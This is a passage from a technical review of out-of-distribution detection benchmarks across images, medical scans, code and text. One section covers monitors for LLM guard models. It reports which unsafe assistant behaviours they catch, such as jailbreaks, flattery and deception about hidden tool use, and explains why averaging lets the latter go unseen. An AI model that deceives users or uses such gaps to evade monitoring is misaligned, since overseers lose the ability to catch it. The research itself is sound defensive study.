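Guglielmo and Masana report both tests for a larger set of detectors on the same ResNet-50, including their own detector, RAS. RAS replaces the sizes of an image's features with those of an average training image, keeping the features in the same order, and then computes the energy. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with the standard result before the full-spectrum one.

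| Detector | Average of five datasets | SSB-hard | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.6 / 67.7 | 72.1 / 56.7 | 82.4 / 69.3 |
| Energy | 84.0 / 66.7 | 72.1 / 52.9 | 88.7 / 73.9 |
| ViM | 84.4 / 69.1 | 65.5 / 45.9 | 98.0 / 93.1 |
| KNN | 82.6 / 66.3 | 62.6 / 43.8 | 97.1 / 90.3 |
| GradNorm | 83.3 / 75.2 | 71.9 / 61.3 | 92.1 / 86.0 |
| RAS | 86.6 / 70.3 | 71.0 / 51.5 | 92.3 / 78.1 |

RAS does best of these six in the standard test but loses more than 16 points in the full-spectrum test. GradNorm is unremarkable in the standard test, which uses new classes alone, but it loses only eight points and comes second overall in the full-spectrum test, just behind ASH at 76.3%.

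The full-spectrum figures also depend on how many shifted images the benchmark includes. If a share w of the normal images is shifted, then

AUROC = (1 − w) · A₀ + w · A₁

where A₀ is the AUROC with only ordinary photographs as the normal images and A₁ the AUROC with only shifted ones. OpenOOD has about 50,000 shifted images and 45,000 ordinary ones, so w is about 0.53. Solving for A₁ on SSB-hard gives about 43% for MSP, 28% for ViM and 52% for GradNorm. ViM therefore rated a shifted picture of a known class as stranger than a new class 72% of the time, which is even worse than its result with ImageNet-OOD. A benchmark with fewer shifted images would hide most of this, and since ImageNet-R supplies about 30,000 of the 50,000, the result says more about paintings and toys than about blur.

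*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises the design for another reason. The known classes appear as photographs, paintings and corrupted images, but the new classes keep whatever style their own datasets have, so the test can't separate the effects of novelty and style. The paper's alternative, ImageNet-FS-X, divides the classes of ImageNet and of its altered versions into known and new, so that both groups include the same styles. A detector that responds only to style would then flag painted known objects and painted new ones about equally often. This would be a fairer test of novelty detection under a change of style, although it covers only the styles for which altered versions of ImageNet exist.

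### Whether a monitor should flag a change of style

Recent papers still disagree about whether a detector should flag a restyled image. *COOkeD* follows OpenOOD and counts it as normal, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also takes detectors from OpenOOD's code, but counts ImageNet-R and corrupted photographs as shifts to detect. A detector that flags every painting of a known object would therefore lose points in the first paper and gain them in the second.

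Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the main argument for flagging such images, which is that a change in appearance can make the network's answers unreliable. They tuned OpenOOD's detectors on new classes as usual, then tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, corrupted photographs and several of BROAD's datasets, counting all the altered images as OOD. Their own detector, which reshapes each feature with a piecewise linear function before computing the energy, ranked second on average in this test and in the top three on each of OpenOOD's four standard benchmarks, so tuning for novelty didn't prevent it from detecting other shifts.

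OpenOOD's figures support the concern about reliability. The ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 54.4% of all the normal images in the full-spectrum test, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images. A monitor that flagged every shifted image would stop a wrong answer about two times in three, but the full-spectrum test would count each of those alarms as an error.

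Zhang and colleagues reply that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a dog in an unusual style something new. They add that discarding the classifier's answer whenever the style changes wastes any ability it has to handle such changes. That ability was limited here, but a classifier trained on more varied pictures would have more of it, so discarding its answers would lose more correct ones.

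The size of the loss depends on the detector. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD's new classes, and counted how many of the classifier's correct answers the monitor would then discard:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted images | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
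| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

On ordinary photographs, ViM discards only slightly more correct answers than MSP. On corrupted photographs, ViM discards 85% of the correct answers and MSP discards 54%. The argument for a style-sensitive monitor is that altered images cause mistakes, but the classifier got these altered images right. ViM's extra alarms on them would be acceptable only if a wrong answer were much worse than a discarded correct one.

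## Medical images with artefacts and changed scanner settings

A hospital's chest X-ray classifier may receive an X-ray of a hand, a chest X-ray taken from the wrong side, an image with a foreign object in it, or an image of a disease it wasn't trained on. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts such inputs into three groups: images unrelated to the task, images that staff took or prepared incorrectly, and correctly taken images of conditions missing from the training data. In tests on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, many detectors performed adequately on the first two groups.

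Unseen diseases were much harder to detect. The team trained chest X-ray classifiers on ten findings and held back four, including an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. No detector picked out the held-back findings significantly better than chance. Known and new findings came from the same collection of X-rays, so a detector couldn't tell them apart by differences between hospitals.

### New scanners and new conditions

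In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The detectors had to flag both changes in image acquisition and new conditions, and the paper reports results for the two separately. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues reject full-spectrum scoring, which counts a known class from a new scanner as normal. They argue that hospitals often can't collect enough varied data for a classifier to generalise, and that detecting the new scanner may then be more useful than trying to generalise to it.

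They used three classifiers. One finds dividing cells in tumour tissue, one identifies the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using MRI brain scans. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for five of the detectors.

| Input | Mahalanobis, all layers | Mahalanobis, last layer | ViM | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, new scanner | 99.2 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 54.5 | 53.4 |
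| Tissue, new tumour type, same scanner | 72.6 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 56.9 |
| Surgery, heavy smoke | 84.4 | 73.8 | 81.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Surgery, new instruments | 96.7 | 58.3 | 68.4 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Brain, new scanner | 100 | 92.6 | 97.6 | 47.9 | 54.5 |
| Brain, stroke | 98.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 | 55.8 | 63.3 |

The two tissue rows, each an average of two datasets, give the clearest comparison because the new tumour types came from the same institute, scanner and staining protocol as the training data. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance separated images from a new scanner almost perfectly but scored only 72.6% when just the tumour type changed. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which respond to edges and colours. The other four detectors did poorly on both.

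The stroke result looks much better than anything Cao and colleagues found for unseen diseases, but the stroke scans came from a different collection. The same detectors do about as well on scans from a new scanner with no new disease, so they may be recognising the source of the scan rather than the stroke.

The all-layer detector also had an advantage because it weights its layers by a regression fitted to normal and OOD validation images, and the OOD images came from the benchmark's own new-condition datasets. Lee and Kang's warning about detectors that learn to recognise particular datasets applies here.

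Light smoke gave the strangest results. On frames where the instrument was still clearly visible, MSP and energy scored about 24%, and the all-layer distance scored 45.7%. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often away from the instrument, in areas that matter little to the classification. That could explain a score near 50%, but not one far below it. A more likely cause is how they divided the videos. The normal test frames came from one operation that the network hadn't seen, whereas the smoky frames came from five operations, four of which had supplied its training data. The smoky frames may therefore have resembled the training data more than the normal frames did, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors catch smoke.

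Across the benchmark, detectors that use only the features did better than those that use logits or probabilities. On the brain scans, the feature-based detectors averaged 92.1% and the others 52.1%. On ImageNet, scores based on logits and probabilities tend to do better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and that medical classifiers have fewer classes, which may keep the features of normal images closer together.

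The number of classes also affects how much information a score like MSP can use. The Alzheimer's classifier has two logits, and MSP depends only on the gap between them. Three of the detectors in the benchmark, including MSP, have identical results on every brain dataset because each one just re-expresses that gap. With 1,000 classes, there are 1,000 logits, so such scores can use far more information.

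### Ink and colour charts on skin photographs

Some changes affect only a small part of the picture. Photographs of skin lesions, for example, often contain pen marks or a colour chart beside the lesion. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that detectors tend to catch these artefacts more easily when their colour resembles the lesion's.

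The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts, and often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene. In later experiments, people were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looked like what they were watching.

The team trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions on photographs without artefacts, and counted any photograph with ink or a chart as OOD. They labelled artefacts by colour in 11,355 images, nearly all of them skin photographs. To decide which colours resemble a lesion, they measured the straight-line distance between each artefact's average red, green and blue values and those of the lesions, which are reddish brown. Charts less than 90 units away counted as similar, which included orange charts at 43 but not black ones at 124.

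They then tested 40 detectors with 3,795 settings in total. Thirty of the detectors work on an already trained classifier. Of these, 17 use its hidden features, and 13 use its output or last hidden layer, sometimes along with earlier features. The other ten detectors need special training or a separate model. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for four detectors on a small ResNet.

| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Red, orange or yellow chart | Green, blue, black or grey chart |
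|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| KNN | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| ViM | 75.3 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 64.0 |
| MSP | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |

Mahalanobis distance scores seven points higher than MSP on red ink and five points lower on the other colours. A hospital that chose its detector by testing on red ink would pick the worse one for most of its pictures, since about 98% of the photographs with a single ink colour have purple or black ink.

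Red ink on a reddish lesion was easier to detect than black ink, although researchers usually assume that an input becomes harder to detect as it becomes more like the training data. Detection seems to depend on how the artefact compares with the part of the image that the classifier uses, which a measure of similarity over the whole image would miss. However, charts that covered more than a tenth of the picture were easy to detect in any colour, and the team left them out.

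### How strong the evidence is

Anthony and colleagues report that when the artefact stopped resembling the lesion, AUROC averaged across ink and charts fell by 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for output-based detectors. This difference comes entirely from ink, where the feature-based detectors lost about 12 points and the output-based ones about one. On charts, both groups lost about two points.

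Only 22 photographs have red ink alone, so an AUROC of 77% has a standard error of about six points from the choice of photographs. The paper's confidence intervals and significance test don't include this uncertainty, because they measure variation between 25 retrained networks tested on the same photographs. The team also picked each detector's best setting separately for each type of artefact. For Mahalanobis distance, this meant picking the best of 66 layers, which probably inflates the score most for the smallest group. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

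The colour-swapped charts are better evidence, because this test compares each picture with a recoloured copy of itself. The team recoloured the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion, keeping the texture in both cases. If the original difference had come from something else in the photographs, such as the kind of lesion that doctors photograph with a red chart, recolouring should not have changed the results. Turning charts black lowered the AUROC for 16 of the 17 feature-based detectors, and giving charts the lesion colour raised it for 12 of them. The changes for Mahalanobis distance were small, from 96.7% to 93.8% with black charts and from 95.4% to 96.1% with lesion-coloured ones.

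Another experiment changed the region that the classifier uses and kept the same artefacts. The team trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on a chest X-ray, and pasted small squares of varying brightness at random positions. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares best, and its AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest squares to the darkest. The team then darkened the heart in every image and trained new networks. Dark squares were now the easiest to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest to the brightest. This is the most direct evidence that resemblance to the region matters, because bright squares would have remained the easiest to detect if they were just easier to see.

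### Why a large colour change can go unnoticed

Anthony and colleagues suggest that this happens because Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the features normally vary a lot. Suppose black ink moves the features by 6 in a direction where the standard deviation is 4, and red ink moves them by 2 in a direction where it is 0.5. The black ink adds 2.25 to the squared distance, while the red ink adds 16. If colour normally varies a lot across skin photographs, even a drastic change of colour will add little to the distance.

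They tested this in three steps.

1. Find the principal directions of the training features, and the variance λₖ along each one.
2. Project the features of images with similar and dissimilar artefacts onto each direction, and measure how well that direction alone separates the two groups.
3. Check whether the directions that separate colours best are also those with high variance.

In one early layer, the rank correlation was 0.47. The team then used the charts to find the five directions most sensitive to colour, and removed them from the features before testing on ink. The gap between red and other ink narrowed for several detectors but not all. Because charts and ink are different objects, this suggests that the directions encode colour in general. To use this remedy, an engineer would still need examples of artefacts sorted by colour.

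The explanation accounts for black ink adding little to the distance, but not for red ink adding more. Red ink probably adds more because the network also responds more strongly to marks that look like lesions. The X-ray experiment suggests this but did not measure it.

Training on randomly altered colours didn't reliably help. With strong alterations, the score for Mahalanobis distance rose to 87.3% on red ink and 75.2% on the rest, leaving a 12-point gap, but the classifier lost 5.5 points of accuracy. MSP ended up much better on the dissimilar colours, at 71.7% against 58.4%.

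The ink artefacts that Mahalanobis distance tended to miss lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points for purple ink and nine for black ink.

### Survival prediction with changed CT settings

A scanner's settings affect the whole image. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-OOD*, studied their effect on networks that predict the course of head and neck cancer from the CT scans used to plan radiotherapy. They took scans of 2,366 patients from 2005 to 2017 and grouped them by four recorded scanner settings. For each setting, the larger group supplied the training data and the smaller group counted as OOD. For example, networks trained on 2 mm slices were tested on 2.5 mm slices.

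Accuracy here means the concordance index, which is the percentage of pairs of patients whose outcomes can be compared in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the index on 100 scans with the usual setting and 100 with the changed one. The last three outcomes concern the cancer returning at its original site, nearby, or elsewhere in the body.

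| Outcome | Pixel spacing | Exposure time | Slice thickness | Tube current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 71.6 → 66.8 | 72.5 → 68.6 | 65.8 → 65.7 | 74.3 → 68.2 |
| Local return | 72.3 → 59.7 | 64.3 → 59.7 | 74.4 → 69.4 | 74.1 → 60.5 |
| Regional return | 79.7 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 61.3 | 74.1 → 57.7 | 69.0 → 63.8 |
| Distant return | 71.0 → 67.8 | 89.1 → 59.3 | 72.1 → 67.5 | 76.5 → 65.3 |

The index fell in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 5.8 points for pixel spacing, 6.5 for slice thickness, 9.1 for tube current and 14.7 for exposure time. The largest drops are also the least certain, because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional return, so a test set of 100 would contain about six. For death, with about 33 events per test set, the index fell by between 0.1 and 6.1 points. The two groups also contain different patients, possibly from different years, so some of the loss may not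 be due to the scanner.

Detectors designed for classifiers mostly failed to detect the change. MSP averaged an AUROC of 51.9% over all 16 cases, and the energy score averaged 43.2%. With 100 scans in each group, a single AUROC can easily be off by eight points, but the energy score's AUROC was below 50% in 15 of the 16 cases.

The energy score rates scans with changed settings as more normal because they tend to have higher logits, which the score treats as a sign of familiarity. Zhao and colleagues divide the years after treatment into eight intervals, and their network's logits describe the risk over those intervals. Most patients get through the early intervals without an event, so training pushes the logits towards large negative values. On scans with changed settings, the network tended to predict a higher risk, and the logits moved up towards zero.

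In a simplified example with three logits, a familiar scan with logits (−6, −5, −4) has an energy of 3.6, and a shifted one with logits (−3, −2.5, −2) has an energy of 1.3. Lower energy counts as more normal, so the shifted scan is scored as the more normal of the two. MSP doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, which may be why it ended up near chance instead of below it.

As an alternative, the team propose HazardDev. The hazard h(tᵢ) is the predicted probability that the event happens in interval i, given that it hasn't happened before. HazardDev adds up the differences between a patient's hazards and the training average:

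HazardDev(x) = Σᵢ (h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ))

HazardDev averaged 57.5%, the best of the detectors tested but still poor. Because its formula keeps the sign of each difference, subtracting the average lowers every patient's score by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. HazardDev therefore ranks patients by their total predicted hazard, so it will flag a very sick patient on a familiar scanner and miss any change of setting that makes patients look healthier.

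HazardDev was also not noticeably better at detecting the changes that did more harm. Across the 16 cases, the rank correlation between its AUROC and the loss of accuracy was 0.05. Some changes that seriously reduced accuracy were hard to detect, while others that had little effect on it were relatively easy to detect.

### What is peculiar to medicine

Much of this would happen with non-medical data too. ImageNet-OOD had already shown that detectors respond more to a change of style than to a new object. The reversed energy scores come from predicting risk over time, and a network that forecasts when a machine will break down could have the same problem. Anthony and colleagues also found their colour effect on factory photographs of pills, where KNN scored 93.3% on red ink and 86.2% on yellow, though from only 18 images. Their results for metal nuts are harder to use because blue and black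 ink were almost equally far from the colour of the metal, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which counts as similar.

The case for flagging covariate shift is stronger in medicine than for paintings of dogs, because an artefact can cover the detail that a diagnosis depends on. Anthony and colleagues argue that a classifier which still gives the right label in such a case is right only by luck, and that the monitor should flag the image anyway.

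Hospitals also have information that most users of image classifiers lack. CT files record each scan's settings, such as slice thickness and exposure time, and Zhao and colleagues used these to build their test groups. Comparing the settings with the range in the training data would have caught every shifted scan in their benchmark without analysing the image. Image files don't record ink on the skin, so hospitals still need a detector that analyses the image to catch artefacts.

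## Source code and text

For a text classifier, a novel class is a topic or request outside its list of labels, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to an assistant that books flights. Covariate shift is a change of source, style or subject that leaves the labels valid, as when a classifier trained to tell good film reviews from bad ones is given restaurant reviews. A source code classifier might identify which programming exercise a program solves. A program for a new exercise then belongs to a novel class. New variable names, a different syntax, another programmer or a later period are covariate shifts, because the program still solves the same exercise.

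### Confidence and perplexity

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two parts. The semantic features φₛ vary with the label, like "best" in a review. The background features φ_b, like "movie" or "book", have the same distribution for every label. If the two parts are independent, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y)

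Semantic shift here includes both novel classes and known labels whose semantic features have changed. Background shift is a covariate shift. The background cancels out, so the MSP of a perfect classifier would not depend on it. The density of the text, p(x) = p(φₛ) p(φ_b), depends on both the semantic and background features, so ordinary variation in the background can hide a semantic change.

They took MSP from RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, and estimated density with GPT-2, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The density score is perplexity:

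PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for seven of their 14 pairs of datasets. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training data | Shifted data | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
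|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| Short film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Long film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp business reviews | Short film reviews | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

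MSP did better on both pairs with new classes, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a new source. Distance and confidence scores showed a similar split on photographs. The evidence on new classes is thin because it comes from only two pairs, and MSP and perplexity were also computed with different language models.

MSP's low AUROC on new sources is not always a fault. The classifier trained on short film reviews was slightly more accurate on Yelp, so there was little reason for a monitor meant to stop mistakes to flag those reviews. Perplexity detects that the text has changed but is a poor guide to whether the change reduces accuracy. Across the 12 pairs with a new source, the rank correlation between AUROC and lost accuracy is 0.20 for perplexity and 0.83 for MSP.

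### Repetition looks normal

Perplexity can also rank shifted text the wrong way round. Arora and colleagues tested perplexity and MSP on altered versions of MNLI that other researchers built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. Perplexity scored 19.6% and MSP 51.6% on a version that adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence. Perplexity scored 4.5% on another version, in which the second sentence repeats the first with one word replaced by its opposite.

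This happens because repetition is easy for language models to predict. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, which gives a perplexity of 20. Adding 20 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.5 each lowers the perplexity to √(20 × 2), or about 6.3, so the odd text looks more normal. Fog probably caused the reconstruction monitor's errors on road signs in a similar way.

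### Code: new exercises and changed programs

*CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on both new exercises and covariate shifts. The table shows the results for a convolutional network that classified Python programs from the Python75 collection by exercise. AUROC is in per cent and lost accuracy in percentage points.

| Shift | MSP | Mahalanobis | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
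| New exercises | 91.3 | 70.5 | – |
| Different tokens | 82.8 | 56.7 | 36.5 |
| Different syntax | 77.9 | 57.8 | 25.8 |
| Later period | 57.9 | 50.0 | 4.9 |
| Different programmers | 48.2 | 50.2 | 0.1 |

MSP did best where the classifier lost the most accuracy. Within each of the other two collections, too, the more accuracy the classifier lost under a covariate shift, the higher MSP's AUROC was.

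Hu and colleagues also ran ODIN, but its results are unreliable. As a check, they split the programs at random, so the "normal" and "shifted" halves came from the same distribution and any detector should have scored about 50%. ODIN scored 62.8% on one collection and 37.6% on another. Each half had thousands of programs, so chance can't explain scores this far from 50%.

*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven tasks. Three are classification tasks: recognising the exercise, finding defects, and deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. One is retrieval, finding the program that matches an English description. The other three are generation tasks: repairing programs, translating between Java and C#, and writing code for updated programming interfaces. The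 pre-trained models RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART were fine-tuned on normal data for each task. CodeT5 and PLBART also handled the generation tasks.

Shi and colleagues define five shifts, all of which leave the task unchanged:

- Token shift changes how often names and other lexical units occur.
- CST shift changes the concrete syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of a program.
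- User shift separates programs by different developers.
- Time shift separates programs from different periods, and includes changes to programming interfaces.
- Language shift changes the programming language.

For exercise classification, they reused the shifted programs from *CodeS*. For most other tasks, they created token and CST shifts by rewriting each test program in a way meant to preserve its meaning, though they warn that some rewrites may have changed it.

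### Classification detectors on code

All nine classification detectors could run live, since they need only the input and the model. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for six of them, averaged over models and datasets.

| Detector | Token | CST | User | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.1 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Energy | 56.6 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 |
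| KNN | 63.4 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| ViM | 58.8 | 57.2 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| GradNorm | 53.8 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 50.0 |

Mahalanobis distance beat MSP by nine points under token shift, whereas MSP had led by a wide margin in *CodeS*. A difference in how much accuracy the classifiers lost may explain the reversal. Token shift lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on the exercises by 23 to 36 points, but lowered that of the pre-trained models by only 2 to 11. In the pre-trained models, the new names could still have changed the features without lowering the confidence much.

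No detector reached an AUROC of 59% under CST shift, although the models lost between 12.6 and 15.7 points of accuracy on Python75. Shi and colleagues conclude that a shift's harm is decoupled from how easily a detector can find it. This result is weaker than it appears, because the AUROC is averaged over five datasets and the loss of accuracy comes from one. The same shift raised accuracy by one to two points on another collection of Python exercises and made almost no difference on the comparison of code pairs. The detectors may have done better than their average where the harm was greatest.

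AUROC also understates how well a detector finds mistakes when a shift affects only some of the programs. Suppose CST shift causes mistakes on 15% of programs, and a detector rates all of these as stranger than any normal program but can't distinguish the other 85% from normal ones. Its AUROC would be 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.5, or 57.5%. A detector that scores in the fifties could therefore be finding most of the new mistakes or very few of them.

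But all nine were poor at detecting shift. At a 5% false alarm rate, none caught more than 15.6% of the programs with token shift or 10.6% of those with CST shift.

### Signals for retrieval and generation

Retrieval and generation models don't choose from a fixed list of classes, so Shi and colleagues used other signals for them. For retrieval, the matching score is the highest similarity between a query and any stored program, and ranking entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates. For generation, sequence likelihood measures how improbable the correct output is under the model, token entropy measures the model's uncertainty as it generates output, and encoder distance measures how far the input lies from normal data in feature space.

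| Task and signal | Use | Token | CST | Time | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: matching score | live | 87.3 | 50.5 | – | – |
| Retrieval: ranking entropy | live | 49.3 | 49.7 | – | – |
| Retrieval: KNN distance | live | 58.4 | 50.7 | – | – |
| Generation: sequence likelihood | offline | 56.8 | 63.5 | 53.2 | 99.3 |
| Generation: token entropy | live | 55.9 | 42.9 | 51.9 | 84.7 |
| Generation: encoder distance | live | 54.8 | 63.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

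The matching score was useful in retrieval because it responded to token shift, which lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 12 to 41 points. CST shift lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Mean reciprocal rank measures retrieval quality as the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct program in the results.

Ranking entropy detected the same token shift no better than chance, perhaps because it depends only on the gaps between candidates. If new names lower three similarities from (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0, −0.1), the matching score falls by 0.3, but the probabilities and their entropy don't change. MSP has the same weakness on images.

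Sequence likelihood can only be used as an offline diagnostic, because it requires the correct output, which is unavailable when the model is in use. Image classifiers did not have this problem. Under language shift, where the translation models' exact matches fell to zero, sequence likelihood reached 99.3%, while token entropy, the best signal available during use, reached 84.7%. The time-shift results for generation are less certain because the test had only 134 problems.

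Shi and colleagues also measured alignment, the cosine similarity between a model's features for matching normal and shifted code. Alignment averaged 0.940 in settings where every performance measure fell and 0.982 in the others. It is another offline diagnostic, because computing it requires already knowing which code has shifted and which normal code it matches.

### Larger language models

Much larger models are also sensitive to surface changes in text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put one typo in each of 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested it had noticed the typos.

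Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether novelty detectors help a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations with an AI assistant as safe or unsafe. They trained their own guard models on a restricted set of conversations, so that they could test them on kinds of unsafe behaviour missing from that set. They then added a detector's score to the guard model's:

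S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations flagged with Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model. Jailbreaks are prompts written to bypass an assistant's safety training.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis |
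|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Unsafe: extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Unsafe: hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Unsafe: insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Safe: translated into Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 |

Perplexity raised the average over all seven unfamiliar unsafe sets from 31.3% to 36.3%, and Mahalanobis distance raised it to 38.1%. The gains were smaller on the larger Gemma 2 27B, where perplexity added 0.3 points and Mahalanobis distance added 3.0, possibly because Feng and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for the model's size.

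The Swahili conversations are a pure covariate shift, because translation changes their language but not whether they are safe. Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them, much as feature-based detectors flagged new scanners and restyled photographs. Perplexity flagged far fewer (10.9%), which seems to conflict with its sensitivity to new sources in the 2021 experiments. But that rate doesn't measure perplexity alone, because the weight λ limits how much perplexity can raise the combined score.

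Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing the average share of unsafe conversations it caught. This fix needs little data, but developers must first know which harmless change is causing the alarms. The benchmark has no set of unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to check whether the detector became worse at catching those.

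### Averaging over a long text

Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's weak results on hidden tool use to averaging. Flattery affects many tokens in a reply, but deception about a tool may affect only a few, and the high perplexity of those few is lost in the average over a long conversation. If five of 500 tokens each add 5 to the total negative log probability, the average rises by only 0.05, which raises perplexity by about 5%.

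Averaging token features can also hide the difference between normal and shifted texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens with two features each. Normal texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and shifted texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average about (0, 0), so a Mahalanobis detector that uses the average can't separate them.

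They then tested detectors on a model trained to summarise BBC news. Mahalanobis distance on averaged input features had an AUROC of 99.8% on chat conversations and 98.6% on Reddit posts, but only 69.0% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The texts most similar to the training data were the hardest to detect, as with new classes close to ImageNet's. Such texts can still cause failures. Earlier researchers found that a summariser trained on the BBC often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". When Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average with learned weights that emphasise different tokens, the AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles rose to 97.5%, without training on any out-of-distribution texts.

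## Monitors judged by the errors they stop

Engineers add a monitor to keep a model's wrong answers from causing harm, but most of the tests above count an alarm as a success if the input was new or changed, whether or not the answer was wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag every departure from the training data, only new classes, or only the inputs that the model gets wrong.

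The traffic-sign classifier shows where these views conflict:

| Input | Flag any departure | Flag new classes | Flag wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy stop sign, read correctly | alarm | accept | accept |
| Foggy stop sign, misread | alarm | accept | alarm |
| Clear stop sign, misread | accept | accept | alarm |
| Sign of an unknown class | alarm | alarm | alarm |

The best argument for flagging any departure from the training data is that developers usually measure accuracy on similar data, so they don't know how far to trust the classifier in fog, even if it reads one foggy image correctly. An alarm may also reveal a failing camera before it causes a mistake.

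The argument for flagging only new classes, which also underlies full-spectrum detection, is that the classifier may cope well with fog but can't be right about a new class. The argument for flagging wrong answers is that they cause the harm, and misreading a stop sign is as dangerous in sunshine as in fog.

### Inputs outside the model's scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for flagging wrong answers. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs it gets right:

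D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor flags everything outside this set. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs make different mistakes, so the perfect monitor for one is not perfect for the other.

Guérin and colleagues object to OOD detection partly because nobody can say where OOD begins. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any of these steps could be the boundary. Whether the network's answer is right is usually clearer, but not always. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one badly bleached picture of a dog should still have the label "dog".

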